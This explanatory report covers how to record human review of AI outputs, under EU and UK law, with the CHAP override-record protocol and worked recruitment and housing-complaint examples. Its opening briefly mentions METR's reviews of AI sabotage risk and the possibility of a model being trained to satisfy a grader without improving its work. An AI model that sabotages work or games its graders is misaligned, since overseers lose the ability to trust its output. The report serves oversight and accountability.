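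METR has openly disagreed with companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) said that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

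In March, METR (2026) released its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in two versions, with an appendix describing how the two versions differ.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some transcripts and scoring rules private. Future models could learn the answers if published transcripts entered their training data, and OpenAI recommends protecting test sets with passwords for a similar reason. Developers could also use a detailed scoring rule to train a model to satisfy the grader without improving its work.

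Those reasons do not apply to simple counts. Without revealing any test questions, an evaluator could report how many transcripts people read, how often they overrode the grader, and how often two reviewers disagreed. It could also share the disputed transcripts confidentially with another evaluator, so that at least one experienced outsider, the kind of reader auditors write for, could check the decisions.

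## What EU and UK law requires to be recorded

EU and UK law require employers and public bodies that use AI to make decisions about people to keep certain records, whereas AI evaluators mostly settle by agreement with developers what they will publish about a disputed judgement. Most of the required records are of events, such as when someone ran the tool. Neither the EU's AI Act nor UK data protection law expressly requires reviewers to write down why they accepted or rejected a model's output. But under data protection law, a decision that nobody properly reviewed counts as automated and gives the person concerned extra rights, so an organisation that claims its staff did review the output needs evidence.

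### Logs, oversight and explanations in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The Act calls the company that supplies such a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In recruitment, the deployer is usually the employer.

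Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. In recruitment software, they might show when a recruiter opened a profile and when they clicked "reject". The provider could add a box for the recruiter's reason, but Article 12 does not require one. It sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Those logs must record who verified a match, but need not record why they thought the faces were the same.

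Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter with all three could still approve a ranking without opening a CV, and neither article requires the recruiter to record what they checked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 180 applications may be in that position.

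Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that keeps its logs only for that minimum will no longer have them when a candidate rejected in January asks about the decision in September. California police must keep the first draft a model writes of a report for as long as they keep the report itself.

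*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, which include recruitment software. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

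| Provision | What it requires | Would it preserve the recruiter's reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can log events automatically | No, only events such as opening a profile |
| Article 14 | People can understand, question and reverse the output | No |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| Article 26 | The deployer assigns trained people to oversee the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
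| Article 86 | The deployer explains the decision if the person asks | Perhaps, but the employer can write the explanation afterwards |

An explanation under Article 86 has the same weakness as an audit note written after an inspector's question. A recruiter who kept no notes has to reconstruct his reasons months later, when he already knows that the candidate is unhappy. The employer may also be unable to explain the ranking. Punzi and colleagues point out that recruitment software often relies on another company's general-purpose model, and that the software's provider may not get enough technical information about that model. This makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system, which in turn affects the candidate.

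### When the duties begin

Almost none of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products subject to certain EU product safety laws.

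Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans is normally a medical device, so it would probably fall under the 2028 date. A tool that only drafts friendly replies to patients may fall under neither date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, into the machinery rules. The National Law Review nevertheless lists machinery among the products covered from 2028.

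Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2026 for years without having to keep the logs.

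A rejected candidate probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, the original date for most of the Act. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them.

### SCHUFA and decisions that follow a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, so it matters how much that person has to do.

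The EU Court of Justice dealt with part of this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculates scores but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

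The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender would not have the information to give one.

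The same reasoning may apply to job applications. If an employer rejects nearly everyone below a certain rank, producing the ranking could count as the decision, even though a recruiter clicks "reject" each time. But a lender who refuses 98% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or may have looked at each applicant's debts and income and reached the same conclusion. A written reason based on something outside the score, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, would be evidence that the lender made its own assessment.

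### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court gave it after the UK left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using software to evaluate people from their personal data. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers the police and other law enforcement bodies, contains the same test.

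If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them comment on and contest it, and have a human review it on request. If a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, none of these safeguards applies. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO, the UK's information regulator, sees the reform as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a right of challenge.

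The ICO explains the test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision early enough to affect the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The requirement for human review applies to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions unreviewed. Designing the software or entering data into it does not count as human review either.

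The draft also states that "you should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision", but it does not specify what the record should contain. An employer could satisfy the literal wording with a log entry showing that a named manager clicked "reject", although that would be poor evidence that she considered anything. The ICO's older guidance, *Documentation*, lists many things to record about a system's design, data and testing, and the training of its users. It does not list a user's reason for following or rejecting the system's result in a particular case.

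The ICO says organisations "should" keep this record, whereas it uses "must" for many other points in the draft. But Article 5 of the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so an employer that offers no safeguards because a manager was meaningfully involved may have to prove that the manager was.

The guidance could still change. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, followed by a code of practice that the ICO is legally required to produce.

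#### What the ICO found at employers

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought they were using recruitment tools only to support decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated in practice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's warning that employers will need a wider range of safeguards than they seem to have in place.

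The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review all of them reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also use their CVs, and then decides. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even if he agrees with the tool.

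The manager in the first example makes both kinds of decision on the same afternoon with the same software. The statement "a manager reviews all applications" would describe both, so an employer needs evidence for each candidate. Candidates with the lowest scores need this evidence most, but a busy manager is least likely to write anything about them.

### One rejected application

Suppose a company is hiring warehouse managers in Dublin and Manchester in 2028, and UK law has not changed by then. The company's new recruitment software uses a language model to rank the 180 applicants for each job and summarise their CVs. One woman applies for both jobs. Each time, the model ranks her 140th and summarises her CV as "Two-year gap. No recent management experience." She wrote in her CV that she ran a night shift of 25 people until she stopped work for cancer treatment. The recruiter reads the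 ranking and the summary and clicks "reject". According to the log, he had her profile open for 12 seconds and did not open her CV.

For the Manchester job, her rights depend on how well he reviewed the application. He spent twelve seconds on it and didn't open the CV, which resembles how the manager treated the red candidates, so the decision was probably solely automated. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the company must explain the decision in her own case, which a general privacy notice does not do. If she challenges the decision, the company must normally act within a month. The new reviewer should have all the original facts and anything she adds, so she can point to the night shift.

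If the recruiter had read her CV and decided that the other candidates' experience was more recent, his involvement would probably have been meaningful, and she would then have no right to these safeguards. Her rights therefore depend on how carefully he reviewed her application, which she cannot tell. The company is the first to judge whether his involvement was meaningful, and the ICO found that employers often get this wrong.

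The cancer treatment could make the rejection unlawful. If the model gave her a lower score because of the gap, the decision may be partly based on health data. UK law restricts solely automated decisions of that kind to narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. Whether the company has broken this rule could depend on what the recruiter did in those 12 seconds.

For the Dublin job, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86 even if the recruiter reviewed her application carefully. The company might reply that its software ranks applicants and that the recruiter preferred people with recent management experience. Even if that were true, she would not learn that the recruiter had never read about the night shift.

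She could also find the omission by asking for a copy of her personal data. People in both countries can do this, with some exceptions, and the copy should include the model's summary of her CV. She would quickly see what the summary left out. The Home Office does not let asylum claimants make that comparison.

| | Available to the candidate | Available to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Her CV, ranking and summary | On request in both countries | Yes |
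| An explanation of the decision | Dublin: on request. Manchester: only if the human review was not meaningful | Any explanation the company gave |
| A new human review and a way to contest the decision | Only if the decision was solely automated | Whether the company offered them, and the results |
| The log of times and clicks | Possibly the entries about her | Dublin: for all 180 applicants, for at least six months. Manchester: whatever the company kept |
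| Technical documents and test results for the software | No general right | Dublin: yes, from the provider. Manchester: the ICO can ask for information about how the company uses personal data |
| The recruiter's reason | Only if someone wrote it down | Only if someone wrote it down |

A review note about the candidate would normally be her personal data, so she could ask for it too. The recruiter therefore has the same reason to be cautious as doctors do. But if he had checked properly, the note would be the company's best evidence that he was meaningfully involved.

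The regulator's main advantage over the candidate is that it can compare applicants. The candidate might learn that the recruiter spent 12 seconds on her application, but the regulator can also see whether he spent 12 seconds on everyone or ten minutes on each of the top 30.

### Override rates and review times

Organisations could use comparisons like this to check reviewers routinely. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations look for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they really assessed its output. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that these reviewers' decisions could count as solely automated. Caputo suggests similar checks for American government agencies, which could monitor how often officials override a model and use random audits to find officials who approve its recommendations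 faster than anyone could check them. An official who never overrides the model, or seems to do so at random, may not be exercising any judgement.

A low override rate may simply mean that the model is accurate. Suppose it gives a wrong recommendation for three candidates in every 100, and a careful recruiter catches two of them and changes nothing else. Her override rate is 2%. The chance that she overrides nothing in 50 applications is

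0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so more than a third of equally careful recruiters would have no overrides after 50 applications. After 300, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and a record of no overrides would be a good reason to look closer. It would still not prove carelessness, because the model might be wrong less often than the company thinks.

An override rate that looks acceptable can also hide the problem the ICO found. Suppose the model recommends interviewing 30 of the 180 applicants and rejecting 150. The recruiter reads the 30 applications carefully and turns down 18, then rejects the other 150 unread. He has overridden 18 of 180 recommendations, or 10%, but none of the low-ranked applicants had a chance of an interview. The company should calculate separate override rates for the applicants the model recommended interviewing and those it recommended rejecting.

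A high override rate is not good in itself either. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of oversight as one in which people step in when the output is wrong and rely on it when it is right. A recruiter who often reverses sound recommendations does not meet the second condition.

Targets would make the figures less useful. If the company required recruiters to override 5% of recommendations, a recruiter with 180 applications would need nine overrides. If she had real doubts about only four, she might also reverse five borderline cases, accepting or rejecting those applicants just to meet the target.

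Review times are imperfect evidence of how carefully someone reviewed. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word CV takes two and a half minutes to read, so 180 of them take seven and a half hours. A recruiter who finishes all 180 in 40 minutes has not read them all in full. But he may not need to. If the job requires a forklift licence and an applicant's first line says she doesn't have one, ten seconds may be enough. And if the company sets a minimum review time, he can meet it by leaving the page open without reading it.

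These figures are better for choosing which decisions to examine than for grading recruiters. For example, a second recruiter could read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the ranking, plus some that the first recruiter rejected unusually quickly. If she would have interviewed several of those people, the model, the first recruiter or both are missing good candidates. The ICO also suggests learning from challenges, because if reviewers often change automated decisions after complaints, the system may have a fault. However, few candidates complain, and those who do may not be typical.

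### Reasons in the gravest cases

For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo suggests requiring officials to give positive reasons for the outcome instead of only approving or rejecting the AI's output. Officials would have to write these reasons even when they agree with the AI, so agreeing would save them no effort.

Caputo does not say which decisions are grave enough, though refusing asylum surely qualifies. The UK's definition of a "significant decision" would be too broad to serve as the threshold. The ICO's examples include automated recruitment, so the definition could cover all 150 rejections. At two minutes each, giving reasons would take the recruiter five hours.

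An employer could require reasons only for applicants who meet all the stated criteria for the job but whom the model ranks low. If there were 25 of them, writing the reasons would take 50 minutes. The woman ranked 140th would be one of them if the advertisement asked for experience of managing a team. If the software showed the recruiter only the model's summary, he might write "no recent management experience" without opening her CV. He should therefore have to cite the part of the CV that decided the matter.

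## A structured record of human changes, with a worked note

A recruiter who has to cite the part of a CV that determined their decision needs somewhere to record the citation, and most offices would have to design their own form. In June 2026, the company Brightbeam AI published a draft standard for such records, the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP). When a person edits a model's output, software that follows CHAP can store the change with the reason for it. CHAP is much less useful when a reviewer skips six pages, or has a doubt and changes nothing. A written note of about 200 words can cover most such skipped pages and doubts.

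### The override record

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a shared workspace in which people and AI agents pass work to one another. Software called a coordinator checks each message, such as a request for a draft or an approval, and adds it to a log that nobody is supposed to edit afterwards.

If a reviewer approves a modified version of an agent's draft, the log receives an override record. In one example, an agent drafted a reply to a customer whose order had arrived damaged.

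| Part of the record | In the example |
|---|---|
| The draft the reviewer started from | The agent's reply, identified by a content hash |
| The change | A new second paragraph in a warmer tone, and an added paragraph saying that the writer has requested a goodwill credit |
| The result | The final reply |
| The rationale | "Tone was too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures." |
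| Tags | "tone-warmed" and "goodwill-credit-suggested" |
| Policies | The refund policy and the limit on goodwill credits |
| The reviewer and the time | Alice, 17 May 2026, 09:23 |
| Whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision | Yes |

A company can count the tags and read the rationale to learn why the reviewer made the changes. This rationale explains the warmer tone but not the credit, which costs the company money. A manager who asks a year later why this customer was offered a credit will find only a tag. A reviewer who makes two changes for different reasons should record both reasons, which is easy to forget when the form has a single box.

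#### The content hash

A content hash is a short code that software calculates from the exact contents of a file. The examples here use SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code whether the file is one line or 40 pages long. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one comma produces a completely different code. Nobody can turn the code back into the text.

Suppose a landlord's log contains the hash of a summary that an officer reviewed in March. In October an ombudsman asks for the summary, calculates the hash of the file the landlord sends, and compares it with the hash in the log. If they match, the file contains exactly the text the officer reviewed. If the landlord has deleted the summary, the ombudsman can't recover it from the hash.

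CHAP can also link the log's entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so Shahid and colleagues let participants sign their own entries and let an outside service keep proof of what the log contained. With such a log, the KPMG staff who wrote minutes after an audit could have added them only as late entries. The design doesn't prevent someone from entering a false statement on time.

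#### Rewording or a different decision

The last row of the table is a flag called "intent_preserved". The reviewer sets it to "true" after rewording the agent's decision and to "false" after replacing it. For example, a law firm partner who raises a contract's liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24 sets the flag to "false". If most overrides in an office are rewordings, its agent probably decides well but writes badly; if most are replacements, the agent's judgement is the problem.

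The length of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the substance. Changing "refused" to "did not respond" in a police report takes three words and may decide a charge. But the flag is optional, and people can disagree about how to set it. In the example of the damaged order, the reviewer added a credit and marked the edit as a rewording, though many managers would call that a different decision.

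*chap-ag2*, a software package that connects CHAP to the agent framework AG2, can record decisions that people made in another program. When it does, it marks every edit as a rewording unless the programmer specifies otherwise. An office that keeps this default will undercount the decisions its staff replaced.

#### Abstentions and timeouts

A reviewer who abstains has looked at a case and declined to decide it, whereas a timeout means nobody answered before the deadline. CHAP records an abstention as its own event, with a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. Both people and agents can abstain.

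If the software stored both timeouts and abstentions as "no decision", managers could not tell what to do about them. Suppose 30 of an office's 200 reviews end without a decision. The office needs more reviewers if 28 of those are timeouts, but better files if 28 are abstentions for insufficient evidence.

The distinction also prevents an office from treating silence as consent. In *chap-ag2*, if nobody approves an action before the time runs out, the software withdraws the review and the action does not go ahead. CHAP handles short questions in the middle of a task differently. An agent can ask the personnel department whether adoption counts as parental leave, and attach a default answer that applies if nobody replies by the deadline. The log must then show that the answer was the default. Otherwise a later reader would take it for a person's judgement, which would be silent replacement.

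### How far CHAP has got

CHAP is at version 0.2. Shahid and colleagues consider it stable enough for experiments and early real-world pilots, but advise anyone who needs firm guarantees to wait for version 1.0. CHAP has two working implementations, in different programming languages, which pass the same tests. Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to build a third.

There appears to be no field evidence on CHAP, and nobody has shown that it helps reviewers decide better or auditors find more errors. The paper describes twelve situations, from a lone programmer to a drug factory, but these are illustrations rather than reports from named organisations. Some include impressive figures, such as the programmer's discovery that 22 of a review tool's 31 false alarms have the same cause. The paper lists pilots and comparative studies among the work still to do.

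Other proposals of this kind are no further along. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a protocol for people to confirm AI agents' decisions, but the draft expired in April 2026.

AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) presents CHAP as supporting the human control that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for. Shahid and colleagues write more cautiously that the protocol does not make a system compliant by itself, and they leave it to each organisation and its regulators to determine what evidence is enough.

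### What a record of edits misses

If a reviewer approves a summary without noticing an omission, the log contains a signed and dated approval of an incomplete summary. The hashes protect it from tampering, but they can prove only that the reviewer gave this approval. Shahid and colleagues explicitly exclude from their protections a person who approves something without reading it.

The record also does not show which parts of the source the reviewer left unchecked. An agent's output can cite its sources by hash, which lets a later reader confirm which file the model used, but not which pages the reviewer read.

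The third gap is that CHAP has no separate place to record doubts. A reviewer may think a date looks odd, fail to settle the question and leave the date alone, so there is no edit to explain. He could mention the date in a rationale, which the protocol lets people attach to an approval. CHAP also lets each organisation decide whether to label statements as, say, assumptions or gaps.

A form can include fields for unchecked pages and remaining doubts. Reviewers cannot report omissions they did not notice, but if they state which pages they read, later readers know where such omissions are most likely to be.

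### A forty-page complaint about mould

Housing complaints are a realistic use for such a form. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services...*, England's Housing Ombudsman, Richard Blakeway, accepts that AI can save landlords time but warns that it cannot make up for a flawed way of working.

Suppose a tenant complains that her housing association took too long to inspect mould in her bedroom. The association aims to inspect within 14 days. The file has 40 pages of letters, emails, call records and photographs, and a model summarises it for the complaints officer. According to the summary, she first reported the mould by phone on 12 January 2026 and the association inspected nine days later. On that account, the association did nothing wrong.

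The officer reads most of the file and finds two earlier written reports. His review note could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Complaint file HC-2291, 40 pages, as saved on 2 March 2026 |
| Model output | First draft of the summary, 2 March, 10:12. Model version 2.3, prompt 14. Copy in the file |
| Pages checked | 1 to 34, read in full before I opened the summary |
| Pages not checked | 35 to 40. I looked at the photographs but did not read the handwritten captions |
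| Omission | Two written reports of mould: the tenant's email of 6 October 2025 (p. 11) and her letter of 24 November 2025 (p. 23) |
| Text before | "The tenant first reported mould by phone on 12 January 2026. The landlord inspected on 21 January." |
| Text after | "The tenant reported mould by email on 6 October 2025 and by phone on 12 January 2026. The file also contains a letter from her about it, dated 24 November 2025. The landlord inspected on 21 January 2026." |
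| Reason for the change | The phone call (p. 29) was not the first report. Our automatic reply (p. 12) shows that the email reached us |
| Still uncertain | Whether we received the letter. The file has only the tenant's copy |
| What would resolve it | The post log for late November. Requested today |
| Effect on the decision | The tenant waited 107 days for an inspection, not 9. Our target is 14. I uphold the complaint about delay, and will set the compensation once I know whether we ignored one written report or two |
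| Reviewer and time | J. Marsh, complaints officer, 3 March 2026, 15:40 |

The officer doesn't write in the new summary that the landlord received the letter, because he doesn't know whether that happened, and he has already asked for the document that would settle the question. The answer can change the compensation but not the finding of delay, since the email alone proves that the landlord knew in October.

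The entry for pages 35 to 40 is probably the hardest to write, because the officer has to admit that he skipped the captions. Suppose the caption on page 37 reads "Black spots, 9 September. Showed the caretaker." Then the tenant waited 134 days, not 107, and the officer missed her first report. An ombudsman with this note would look at those six pages first, and might rightly criticise him. Reading the captions is part of the job when a complaint depends on the date of the first report, and admitting that he skipped them does not excuse it.

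If the landlord used CHAP, the override record would have a place for the officer's edit, his reason, his name and the time. He would have to mention the unchecked pages and the question about the letter in the rationale, with everything else. The flag for a changed decision would fit awkwardly because he edited a summary, not a decision, although the edit reversed the result.

### "Reviewed and amended"

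Suppose the officer does the same work but writes only "Reviewed and amended, J. Marsh, 3 March 2026". The tenant thinks the compensation is too low and goes to the ombudsman.

| The ombudsman's question | With "reviewed and amended" | With the full note |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the summary, and when? | J. Marsh, on 3 March | J. Marsh, on 3 March at 15:40 |
| How much of the file did he say he read? | No answer | 34 of the 40 pages |
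| What did the model leave out? | Clear only if the landlord kept the first draft | Two written reports, on pages 11 and 23 |
| Did the omission matter to the decision? | No answer | Yes, the wait was 107 days and not 9 |
| What was still in doubt? | No answer | Whether the letter arrived |
| Where might there be another omission? | Anywhere in the file | Most likely on pages 35 to 40 |
| Did he really read all the pages he listed? | He listed none | Not proven, but he could not have found the email and the letter in the summary |

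The short version would be equally true if the officer had only corrected the spelling of the street. Even if the landlord kept the first draft, the ombudsman could not tell from comparing the two summaries that the officer had doubts about the letter or had left six pages unread.

Neither version settles whether he decided correctly. The ombudsman still has to judge whether 107 days was unreasonable and how much the landlord should pay.

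The person reading the note may also be using a model. The Property Ombudsman, a separate body that handles complaints about property agents, already uses AI to help with its growing and increasingly complex caseload, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. A model summarising the landlord's file could drop the line about unchecked pages. Putting that line under its own heading makes it easy for a person to find.

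### Matching the note to the stakes

A reminder for a staff meeting doesn't need a record this detailed. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts an existing approval, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, as enough for many uses. Agencies add a log of who reviewed what "if deemed appropriate", and audit the log if the use calls for it. For repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need a more detailed account of the risks and the human review.

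In Oregon's low-risk example, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would do harm if wrong, mainly names, dates, amounts, citations and conclusions. This is sensible for an internal memo but a poor way to find omissions. Both dates in the model's summary of the mould complaint were correct, and only the word "first" was wrong. A reviewer who confirmed the phone call and the inspection could have approved the summary.

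The New Zealand government's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, on Digital.govt.nz, includes an example of a summary for a public website. It tells the writer to check that no key context is missing and to have a colleague review the text. It does not ask either of them to write down what they checked, which seems right for a summary that links to the full document.

An office also needs a way to decide which cases get which treatment. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, proposes four levels. At the lower two, the work goes ahead with or without a spot check, and at the upper two, it stops until a person has dealt with it. Seck tested the design on only 11 cases. Shahid and colleagues give a sample policy in which the most critical tasks always get a full review and the treatment of others depends on the model's reported confidence. Below 70%, a person reviews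 everything, from 70% to 85% someone does a spot check, and above that most outputs go through. Confidence is a risky basis for skipping a review, because a model can report 95% confidence in a summary that leaves out two letters. Basing the decision on how the office will use the output is safer.

Suppose the housing association produces 2,000 AI-assisted documents a month and sorts them by use.

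| Use | Record of the review | Documents | Writing time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reminders, appointment letters | The existing approval | 1,600 | None | None |
| Replies about repairs or rent | One line on what the officer checked and changed | 340 | 30 seconds | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Decisions on complaints or evictions | Full note | 60 | 8 minutes | 8 hours |

The records take its staff almost 11 hours a month in total. Writing a full note for all 2,000 would take about 267 hours, and by the second week most of the notes would probably say "checked, no issues". These times don't include reading the files, which an officer has to do anyway to decide a complaint.

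Some documents will change category. An officer who has a model summarise a file to refresh her memory before a phone call doesn't need to write a note. But if a colleague finds that summary a month later and relies on it to refuse compensation, that colleague should check it against the file and write the note.

### Keeping prompts and outputs

A note that cites page 11 is useful only while that page is available, so an office has to decide how long to keep the source, the prompt and the first draft. National archives differ on how long that should be.

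The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) gives agencies a lot of discretion to delete AI material. Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether staff rely on it in a decision or circulate it. A prompt that the agency saves in its own system and uses for official purposes is probably a record. A search result that nobody acts on probably isn't, and preliminary drafts that nobody circulates may not be either.

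NARA lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one they use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might treat the first draft of the mould summary as intermediary and delete it once the officer had saved the corrected version. Nobody could then confirm what the model had left out. But the agency would have good reason to keep the draft, because NARA also expects the agency's policies to allow proper scrutiny and protect the rights of people affected.

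Australia's advice suits review notes better. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* says agencies may treat AI outputs they rely on for decisions as major drafts. They should keep such an output if it contributed significantly to the final record or is evidence of the decision. They may also need to keep the prompts and inputs, and should consider whether to use AI for the task if they cannot capture the ones they need. They can discard minor drafts of routine documents.

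The National Archives of Australia also has a rule that an agency filing a model's transcript without review should mark the record as AI-generated and unconfirmed. That label is more useful to a later reader than a vague "reviewed".

Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) rejects a single retention period for AI records, because the period depends on a record's content and function. dns.govt.nz's *Public information and AI* likewise says that AI does not change what counts as a public record.

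An English housing association does not have to follow any of these archives, but it could adopt a simple version of the Australian approach. For a complaint decision, it would keep the file, the prompt, the first draft and the note until the tenant can no longer challenge the decision, then delete them together. For an appointment letter, it could delete the draft as soon as the letter goes out.

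#### Private information in the record

Keeping more records also means more data could be exposed if something goes wrong. In October 2026 the Housing Ombudsman announced that an IT security incident at a third party had affected its case management system. Complaint files can contain details of tenants' health, children and debts, and every extra copy has to be protected.

Reviewers can reduce the risk by citing a page instead of copying from it. If the tenant's email also described her son's asthma, the officer could write only "email of 6 October (p. 11)". The ombudsman could open the page, and the note would contain nothing about her son.

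Logs that nobody can delete are a harder problem, because people in the EU and the UK can sometimes require an organisation to erase their data. Shahid and colleagues list this conflict among CHAP's unsolved issues. For now they recommend storing sensitive text separately and putting only a reference and a hash in the log, so that the organisation can delete the text and leave the log intact. The advice is easy to forget. In their own motor insurance scenario, the message that opens the claim mentions a recent bereavement in the customer's household, and every accepted message goes into the permanent log.

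The reviewers' colleagues have an interest in this too. When the law firm's partner corrects the liability cap, she or he adds the tag "junior-escalation-miss" and explains that the junior should have noticed the client's name. Shahid and colleagues regard a count of such tags as the firm's best guide to training. It may be, but a single slip would stay in the client's file for as long as the firm keeps the log, and the client's lawyers might one day read it. The file need only record that the cap was wrong for this client and why. The partner could raise the missed warning with the junior directly, and the firm could count such cases in a separate training record that it deletes after a year.
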